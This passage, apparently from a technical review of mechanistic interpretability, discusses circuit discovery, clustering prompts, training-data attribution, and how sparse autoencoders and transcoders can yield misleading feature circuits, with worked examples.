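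A failed transfer does not prove that the mechanism is different. The choice of search prompts can also change the circuit, and the error estimate covers only the choice of test prompts. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of one variant into halves and ran the search on each, the two circuits had an intersection over union (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one) of 0.58. Some of the smaller failures may therefore come from noise in the search. One of the seven pairs counts as a failure because its shortfall of 5.9 percentage points exceeds the error limit of 5.3. Search noise is less likely to explain shortfalls of 30 points or more.

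Circuits with different edges can still transfer between prompts. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an IoU of 0.35, but using one in place of the other lowered faithfulness by at most 0.03.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to group the prompts by how the network processes them, then find a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

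1. Calculate the EAP-IG score of every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Run the usual search on each cluster.

In all three models, when the prompts came from a mixture of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, even though the method had no access to the task labels. For GPT-2 small, it sorted IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven clusters. The circuits for the sequence-completion clusters scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. When Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, every group's circuit worked fairly well on both tasks.

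The results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, clustering mostly separated the two variants. The clusters' circuits showed a clear division in four of those pairs, while the circuits of random groups showed a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those of random groups. The method also had to be given the number of variants. When the number of clusters was set automatically, it was typically ten for a mixture of two or three variants.

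Unlike designing a task by hand, clustering does not require the researcher to guess in advance which differences between prompts matter. It split IOI prompts roughly by name order in GPT-2 small but not in Qwen, which matches the transfer results for those two models. Rai and colleagues stress that the clusters are hypotheses. The clusters depend on the accuracy of the edge scores, and researchers still have to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common and test whether their circuit differs from the others.

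### Choosing a few informative prompts

Clusters also suggest a way to reduce the number of prompts. A coreset is a small, weighted subset of a dataset that gives nearly the same result as the whole. Let $s_i$ be the list of edge scores on prompt $i$, and let each of the $n$ prompts have a representative $r(i)$ in the subset. If each representative's weight is the number of prompts it stands for, the error in the average score is at most the average distance between a prompt and its representative:

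$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{r(i)}\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\|s_i - s_{r(i)}\big\|.$$

This saves no computation if the search uses only the average scores, because choosing the representatives already requires every $s_i$. It could save a lot if it is followed by a search that needs more computation. With 50 representatives in place of 1,000 prompts, ACDC on GPT-2 small would need at most 1.6 million runs instead of 32 million.

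A random sample of 50 prompts would take just as little compute, and may be good enough when the prompts are all alike. Edge Pruning's IOI circuit was nearly as faithful with 200 training prompts as with 100,000. A coreset would be more useful if a few prompts relied on a different mechanism. If those prompts made up 2% of the dataset, a random sample of 50 would miss them all 36% of the time. A coreset could include one, but with a weight of 2% it would hardly affect the average, so the search would also have to require good performance on each group of prompts, for example by maximising the lowest group score.

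Active selection chooses prompts during the search instead of beforehand. Suppose {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} score equally well on the current prompts. The researcher could run both circuits on a large pool of unused prompts and add the ones where the two outputs differ most. If B has no effect on some of these prompts, the two circuits are not interchangeable. But prompts chosen this way are unrepresentative, so the final test would need a separate random sample.

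These uses of coresets and active selection in circuit discovery are only proposals. Rai and colleagues tested a related baseline, adapted from Franco and colleagues (2026), which takes the most central prompt in each cluster and uses that prompt's circuit for the whole cluster. The baseline does not test whether a weighted set of prompts can replace the full set in a search, or whether choosing prompts actively leads to a better circuit.

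### Datamodels

The same methods can select training examples, with $S$ as a set of examples and $f(S)$ as the output of a network trained only on $S$. Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. They trained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For a given test image, they recorded each network's margin (the right class's logit minus the highest wrong one). They then used Lasso to fit

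$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j.$$

The coefficient $w_j$ estimates how much training image $j$ raises the margin on that test image. COAR later applied the same kind of regression to components. Unlike COAR, a datamodel requires training a new network for each observation. The published data covers 300,000 training runs, though researchers can reuse them for every test image.

Leaving out one image at a time would take 50,000 retrainings, plus one run on the full dataset, and each retraining would provide information about only one image, whose effect is likely to be tiny. Training a network on a random half of the images provides information about all 50,000 coefficients at once.

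A linear formula cannot represent interactions between training images. Butler and colleagues therefore applied ProxySPEX, their method based on boosted trees, to the same 300,000 results for 60 randomly chosen test images. They looked for redundant training images, whose joint influence is less than the sum of their separate influences (like A and B in the four-component example), and synergistic ones, whose joint influence is greater than that sum (like C and D).

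To find redundant and synergistic pairs of training images, Butler and colleagues rewrote the fitted formula in terms of products and checked the sign of each pair's coefficient. If both images belonged to the test image's class, they treated a negative coefficient as redundancy and a positive one as synergy. If at least one belonged to another class, they reversed the signs, because images from other classes usually lower the margin.

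The redundant pairs were mostly near-duplicates that resembled the test image. The synergistic groups often combined images with different features, and some included images from several classes, which may together determine the boundary between those classes. The rule is only a heuristic, and for one frog image it labelled two redundant bird images as synergistic. Butler and colleagues attribute this error to strong interactions with other images.

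They present these interactions as pictures and do not test them by retraining. A direct test would train networks without the first image of a pair, without the second, and without both. If the pair is redundant, removing both should lower the margin by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of that average. Giving example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $L(z)$ is the loss on $z$. Any quantity $m(\theta)$, such as the loss on a test example, therefore changes by about

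$$-\epsilon\, \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla m.$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and a loss of $(\theta - z)^2/2$. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean of the data, and $H = 1$. If ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14, the formula predicts that removing it changes the mean by $(5 - 14)/10 = -0.9$, while the true change is $-1$.

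For CIFAR-10, this method needs one trained network and one gradient per training image instead of 300,000 networks. $H$ would have about $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries for a model with 160 million parameters, so researchers approximate it. Zhang and colleagues note that the derivation also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. The estimate for a group of examples is the sum of their separate estimates, so it cannot detect redundancy or synergy. Zhang and colleagues describe a compromise, TRAK, which estimates a datamodel after transforming the problem into a convex one.

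### Tracing a head to its training data

The quantity $m$ can also measure what one component does. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses this to find the training data responsible for particular attention heads. It sets $m$ to a score for how well the head performs its function, and calculates the gradients and $H$ only for that head's parameters.

The study examined induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia networks with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just occurred again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. For each network, the study scored every training sample from the period in which the heads emerged.

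They then repeated that part of training with the same random seeds and the same order of data. In one version, they blocked the gradients from the samples with the highest influence, at most 10% of the total. In another, they inserted extra copies of those samples. As controls, they blocked or copied the same number of random samples. Blocking the influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and copying them made the heads develop faster. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect.

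This is good evidence that the scores identify samples that affect a head's development. The samples affect how fast the heads form more than whether they form. The heads eventually reached similar induction scores whether the influential samples were blocked or copied, and the induction scores still rose noticeably even when the experimenters blocked a random 95% of all samples. Chen, Luo and Pan go further than this evidence supports when they describe the selected samples as necessary for a head's development.

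The 10% of samples with the most influence accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters. The influential samples for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for other induction heads, but not with those for other kinds of heads. This supports grouping the induction heads together, independently of evidence from ablating them.

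The same changes to the data also raised or lowered the models' in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the text. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The evidence may be less direct, because the experiment changed the training data for the whole network, not just the induction heads, and repetitive text could also have trained other components that help with in-context learning.

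They also applied the scoring to two larger models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Retraining these would have taken too much compute, so the evidence comes only from inspecting the top-ranked samples. Their work on learned features is preliminary and gives only qualitative examples.

### Tracing a regression over learned features

This method requires a component whose function is already known, but researchers may not know the circuit for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead trace the coefficients of a regression. They chose 75 learned features in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and used these features to predict the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't".

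The method is ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. Unlike Lasso, it shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, so the selection happens entirely in the choice of the 75 features. If $X$ holds the feature activations and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the coefficients are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Habibi and colleagues used 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they took one training step and measured how it changed the activations and refusal probabilities on a separate set of prompts. The formula for $W$ converts these changes into an estimated change in each coefficient. This shows whether an example mainly affects the features it should. For instance, training on a refusal of a violent request might mostly change the coefficient of an unrelated feature.

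As a check, Habibi and colleagues retrained without the examples whose main effect was on unintended features, and they report that accuracy improved by up to 4.5 percentage points over full fine-tuning. However, the regression is a poor model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted 69.6% of the model's decisions, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. It did better on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. They therefore treat the coefficients as rough indications of how features relate to refusal, so a training example that changes a coefficient has not necessarily changed the mechanism behind refusal.

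## Selecting among features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Unlike heads, neurons and weights, which are already part of the network, learned features have to be produced by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first selects a few features to describe the activations at each token, and a circuit search then selects among those active features. If the SAE's features don't match anything the original network computes, even a perfect search will return a misleading circuit.

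### The basic autoencoder

An SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

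The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The decoder directions need a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*).

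The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. Suppose $x$ contains one feature with a true strength of 1, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The loss is then

$$(1 - z)^2 + 0.4z.$$

The loss $(1-z)^2 + 0.4z$ has slope $-2(1-z) + 0.4$, which is zero at $z = 0.8$. The loss at that point is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.4 at the true strength of 1. In general, with a penalty weight of $\lambda$, a true strength of $a$ becomes $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Lasso shrinks regression coefficients in the same way.

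Gao and colleagues measured the effect by keeping each token's set of active features fixed and readjusting only their strengths. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality to SAEs trained without the penalty, so the penalty also harms reconstruction in ways other than making the strengths too small.

### Encoders without shrinkage

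TopK, the encoder that Gao and colleagues recommend, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the loss doesn't need a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the remaining strengths. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, regardless of its complexity.

JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder outputs 1 when a feature is present and anything up to 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU keeps the false values. Subtracting 0.3 from every value before the ReLU removes them but also reduces the true value to 0.7. JumpReLU with $\theta = 0.3$ removes them and leaves the true value at 1.

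Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. Dropping a feature of strength $a$ raises the squared error by $a^2$ and lowers the penalty by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the total loss is therefore lower if the SAE keeps any single feature stronger than about 0.63, and lowest if it keeps that feature at full strength.

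The threshold $\theta$ is hard to train because moving it slightly doesn't change a single input's loss unless a reading lies exactly on it. The average loss over all inputs does change, since raising the threshold removes features whose readings were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from readings in a narrow window around $\theta$ and use it as the gradient. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features, and people found the two kinds of SAE's features about equally interpretable.

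Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from signal processing:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the residual.
2. Find the feature direction with the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Use that inner product as the feature's strength, and subtract the feature's contribution from the residual.
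4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The second step matters when directions overlap. For example, if the directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and the activation is $(1, 0.3) = d_1 + 0.3 d_3$, then their inner products with the activation are 1, 0.98 and 0.3. A one-step encoder that keeps the two largest inner products will choose $d_1$ and $d_2$, although $d_2$ scores highly only because it resembles $d_1$. Matching pursuit chooses $d_1$, subtracts it to leave $(0, 0.3)$, and then chooses $d_3$.

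### When a sparse code is unique

Even a perfect encoder may have several codes to choose from. The activation $(1, 0.3)$ also equals $0.6 d_1 + 0.5 d_2$, which has the same number of active features and a smaller L1 norm. Two methods can therefore fit the same activations exactly and disagree about which features are present:

| Activation | Code from matching pursuit | Exact code with the smallest L1 norm |
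|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.3)$ | $d_1 + 0.3 d_3$ | $0.6 d_1 + 0.5 d_2$ |
| $(1.9, 0.6)$ | $1.9 d_1 + 0.6 d_3$ | $1.1 d_1 + d_2$ |

If the network wrote $d_1 + 0.3 d_3$ in the first case and $1.1 d_1 + d_2$ in the second, each method is correct in one case, but the activations are not enough to determine which one.

A classical theorem gives a condition that rules this out when the dictionary is known. Let the mutual coherence $\mu$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different feature directions of length 1. If a code has fewer than

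$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

active entries, no other code with as few entries gives the same activation. Minimising the L1 norm of an exact fit will also find it.

To see why the code is unique, suppose two different codes give the same activation, and let $v$ be their difference, with $m$ non-zero entries. The directions weighted by $v$ add up to zero, so the other $m - 1$ terms must cancel the one with the largest entry, $|v_i|$. Each of those overlaps direction $i$ by at most $\mu$ and has a weight of at most $|v_i|$, so cancellation needs $(m-1)\mu \ge 1$, or $m \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. Two codes with $s$ non-zero entries each differ in at most $2s$ places, so they can't give the same activation if $s < (1 + 1/\mu)/2$. In the three-direction example, $\mu = 0.8$ and this limit on $s$ is 1.125, so the theorem covers only codes with one active feature.

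The coherence can't be very small if there are many more features than dimensions. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the Welch bound gives

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a dictionary of 16,384 features has a $\mu$ of at least 0.035. The limit is therefore at most 14.7, and the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. If the dictionary contained two nearly synonymous features with an inner product of 0.5, the guarantee would cover only one active feature.

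Published SAEs use far more active features than this. Gao and colleagues compare many of their GPT-2 small SAEs at 128 active features per token. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies an image-generating network, reports transcoders with 23 to 605 active features out of 49,152. A dictionary of that size could guarantee a unique code for 605 active features only if the activations had about 47,600 dimensions, almost one per feature.

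This doesn't prove that these SAEs fail, because the theorem allows for the worst possible combination of features. Suppose 30 features are active with strength 1, and each overlaps some inactive feature by 0.035. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the inactive feature gets a reading of 1.05, as if it were active. If the signs are random, a typical reading is only about 0.19. The combinations in real text may be far from the worst.

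The difficulty remains at 128 active features even with random signs. The typical false reading is then about 0.4, and about a tenth of the inactive features would read above 0.5, so a one-step encoder with that threshold would switch on some 1,700 wrong features. Methods that subtract the contribution of features they have already found can do better. Costa and colleagues cite a proof that matching pursuit can recover the right features from a highly coherent dictionary if the overlaps are confined to small groups.

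Their experiments with images of handwritten digits fit this. The matching-pursuit SAE learned a more coherent dictionary than the one-step SAEs, but the directions it chose for any one image overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that what remains after each step is usually almost at right angles to every direction chosen so far, although the algorithm guarantees this only for the latest one. However, the theorem assumes that the correct dictionary is already known, while an SAE also has to learn its dictionary.

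### Whether the features are the network's own

The wrong dictionary can score better on a sparsity objective than the right one, even with unlimited data. Suppose a network represents "US city" and "New York" as perpendicular unit vectors $c$ and $n$, so its activation for New York is $c + n$. An SAE with features for $c$ and $n$ uses two features for New York, while an SAE with features for $c$ and the combined direction $c + n$ uses one. Both reconstruct every city perfectly, but the second is sparser, and its L1 norm for New York is 1.41 instead of 2.

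This problem is called feature absorption. The second SAE's "US city" feature does not activate on New York, because a more specific feature activates instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a feature for US cities with a few exceptions. A circuit search on prompts about Chicago would find the general feature and miss the one that carries the same information for New York. The circuit would then fail on New York, even if the network handles both cities the same way.

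The activations also don't determine how many features should be active per token, and different measures favour different numbers. With one active feature per token, the SAE in this example has to merge $c$ and $n$. Gao and colleagues varied the number for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. For each of 61 classification tasks, they found the single feature that best predicted the label. Predictions improved as more features were active and then deteriorated. Simple explanations in terms of token patterns fitted best when few features were active, whereas ablating a feature affected fewer output tokens when many were active. The ablation trend reversed at 512 active features, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the activations.

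We can't decide the matter by reconstruction either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token if it had a separate direction for every possible activation. Such an SAE would explain nothing, even though it would be as sparse and accurate as possible.

The features also depend on the encoder and the size of the dictionary. Costa and colleagues trained five encoders on the same digit images, each with 1,000 features. The ReLU encoder learned features that looked like whole digits, while TopK and JumpReLU learned pen strokes. Matching pursuit learned both kinds and used the digit-like features first. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and the features became more specific as the dictionary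 grew. If the network has one general mechanism for producing "during", the dictionary splits it among several features.

Training the same SAE with several random seeds is a basic check for this kind of arbitrariness. But agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the features are the network's own, since the objective in the New York example favours the absorbed dictionary whatever the seed. Another control is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, as Cao and colleagues did for masks. Random layers still pass on information about which word they received, so an SAE could find a clean feature for some word in a network that has learned nothing. An interpretable feature is evidence of learning only if an SAE trained on the random network doesn't find a similar one.

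In comparisons within trained networks, learned features have narrower effects than the obvious alternatives. In GPT-2 small, ablating one feature affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the output tokens, while ablating one dimension of the residual stream affected 60%. Their narrower effects make learned features better units for a circuit, but don't show that the network computes with those features.

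### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, carry out the second round of selection. They keep the SAE's mistakes in the calculation by writing each activation exactly as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The formula changes nothing about how the network runs. But a search can now ablate each feature and each error term separately.

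In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks et al. trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of every feature and error term, and kept those with effects above a threshold. They selected the connections between them in the same way, and set everything outside the circuit to its average value.

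On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes removed the model's ability to choose the right verb form, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect. One circuit was for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some of its features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Others detected the start of the clause "that the managers like" and helped carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where a final group promoted the matching verb forms. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, because Marks and colleagues had set a high threshold to keep it readable.

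The comparison with neurons makes the features look better than they are, because an error term counts as one node but holds a whole vector of uninterpreted numbers. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the attention and MLP error terms did moderate harm, but removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupted the model. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words, which may not occur in the test sentences.

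The error terms matter in larger models too. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual scale, where 0% means setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale.

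An application called SHIFT gives better evidence that the features are useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier identified profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The person had no examples that separated gender from profession, so the features' apparent meanings must have been roughly right.

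### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turns the features before it into the features after it. A transcoder, introduced for language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), has the same sparse design but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder can then replace the layer, and a researcher can read the connections between features from its weights.

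Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The purpose is to avoid long chains in which several layers only strengthen the same feature. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained separately for each layer.

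Replacing every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with the largest of these transcoders preserved the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoders' exact error at every layer and token, as Marks and colleagues do. They also hold the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from that prompt. The outputs match the network's exactly only because the errors have been added back.

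With those quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and errors. Each contribution is an edge in what they call an attribution graph. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they select again. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide by the total going into the same node, which gives a matrix $A$ of shares. The influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is then an entry of

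$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

If a token supplies 80% of a feature's input and that feature supplies 75% of the output's, the influence along this path is 60%. The pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, four pruning thresholds gave these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
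| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues call the last column "completeness". It measures how much of the graph the kept features account for, so it does not measure whether the rest of the network could still perform the behaviour.

Taking absolute values means that two large contributions that cancel each other count as highly influential. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show why attention went to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went there because the earlier name also followed "Aunt". By default, the graph also omits features that matter because they were suppressed, such as the features for being unable to answer that Claude 3.5 Haiku's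 features for known people switch off.

Perturbation experiments test whether the graph's steps occur in the original network. Across pairs of features, the graph's influence score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the original network and in its substitute had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over later layers and were worse for larger dictionaries, even though larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. The graphs therefore predict the effects of a perturbation reasonably well for a step or two, but poorly many layers later.

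### Selecting features before interpreting them

Describing a feature takes computing time or human effort, so it makes sense to discard irrelevant features first. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) do this for cross-layer transcoders in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*. They score a feature by applying attribution patching to what it writes at each later layer and summing the results over the layers. For each prompt, they keep the $K$ highest-scoring feature occurrences.

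They then adjust the ranking for cooperation. A feature $b$ just below the cut-off gets a bonus if it works well with features $c$ that are safely above it, measured by

$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}),$$

where $M$ is the performance recovered. To limit the computation, they sample eight partners for each candidate and use the median. In the four-component example, C and D have a synergy of 4 and A and B have a synergy of −6. If C is already safe, the bonus can bring in D. If both are below the cut-off, neither gets any help from the other. Negative values don't count, so the method can still keep both A and B.

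On indirect object identification (IOI), the adjusted ranking was better at small budgets:

| Model | $K$ | Faithfulness, plain score | Faithfulness, with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Choosing 50 occurrences with synergy matched choosing 75 without it on KL divergence, which would leave a third fewer occurrences to interpret. But with 50 occurrences, the circuits recover only about a third of the behaviour, and faithfulness varies greatly between prompts.

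About 4,000 randomly chosen active features were needed to match the divergence of the best 100, so most features active on a prompt contribute little to this task. Patching one feature at a time did about as well as the synergy method at $K = 50$ but then stopped improving, because only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the features.

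One feature kept only because of the synergy bonus, in the first layer of Llama, responds to words beginning with "J". It strengthened the effect of a later feature for given names, and overlapped with another first-layer feature for "Jacob". This might be how Llama recognises names, or it could be an artefact of the transcoder, since a sparse dictionary can on its own create a "Jacob" feature that duplicates part of a "J" feature.

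### How a transcoder can learn a different mechanism

Olah argues that replacing SAEs with transcoders raised the stakes. An SAE only describes activations, so a poor choice of features makes the description awkward. A transcoder performs a computation of its own, which may differ from the network's. In his absolute-value example, the transcoder memorised a list that recurred in the training data. Call that list $p$, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The memorising unit has the form

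$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - b).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 2$, this gives exactly the right answer when $x = p$. If the first number changes from 1 to 0.9, the network changes only its first output to 0.9. But the unit's input falls from 3 to 2.9, so the unit changes all three outputs to 0.9. The error appears only when the input moves away from the memorised list, so a low reconstruction error on the training data doesn't reveal it.

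Olah found that such memorising units depend on the combination of how often the list recurs and how strongly the loss rewards sparsity. When the memorising unit appeared, the transcoder's ordinary units also rotated so that they stayed inactive on the repeated list.

The remedy he tried compares slopes as well as outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that records how much each output changes with each input. At $p$, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal for the first three numbers and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising unit's Jacobian has 1s in all nine places. Olah adds a penalty on the difference,

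$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

and estimates it by multiplying both matrices by random vectors, which avoids calculating them in full. In the example, this removed the memorising unit and left the ordinary units slightly rotated.

A transcoder might evade the penalty by using barely active units with large weights, which correct the slopes but add little to an L1 penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that each also help represent other features, the Jacobian contains traces of those features, which a good explanation should leave out.

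### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong, because an early feature can write directly to a late layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 result, demonstrates it on a hand-built network with two MLP layers. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

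$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer combines them with a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer, because it had learned a lookup table in the first. Four features each detected one of the four inputs for which the expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Another four handled the false cases. Transcoders trained separately for each layer found the real second step, reading $e$ to $h$ and computing the answer from them.

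The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut, the lookup table. When the expression is true, the lookup table needs only one active feature, while a description that follows the network needs three, one for each XOR and one for the AND. The penalty also depends on the size of a feature's output, but it treats the output vectors for all layers as one long vector. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of four layers makes a vector of length 2, not 4, so the extra layers add less to the penalty than they would if each layer's length were counted separately.

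In the online discussion of the result, one reader argued that this matters only if the substitute makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1. Such a test could miss the problem. Consider an idealised lookup table made of four units,

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big),$$

one for each choice of signs. Their sum equals the network's final output for every input between −1 and 1, including all the fractions. But if an experimenter sets $e$ to $h$ to zero, the network's answer is always 0, while the lookup table carries on as before. An intervention on the intermediate step exposes the difference and no ordinary input in that range can.

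The evidence from real models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had over three times as many active features as later ones, while separate transcoders trained under the same conditions had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily through the network with separate transcoders.

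Separate transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same completion. Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The separate transcoders contained late-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs, which contributed to the prediction along with features for words about selling. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had only memorised the phrase.

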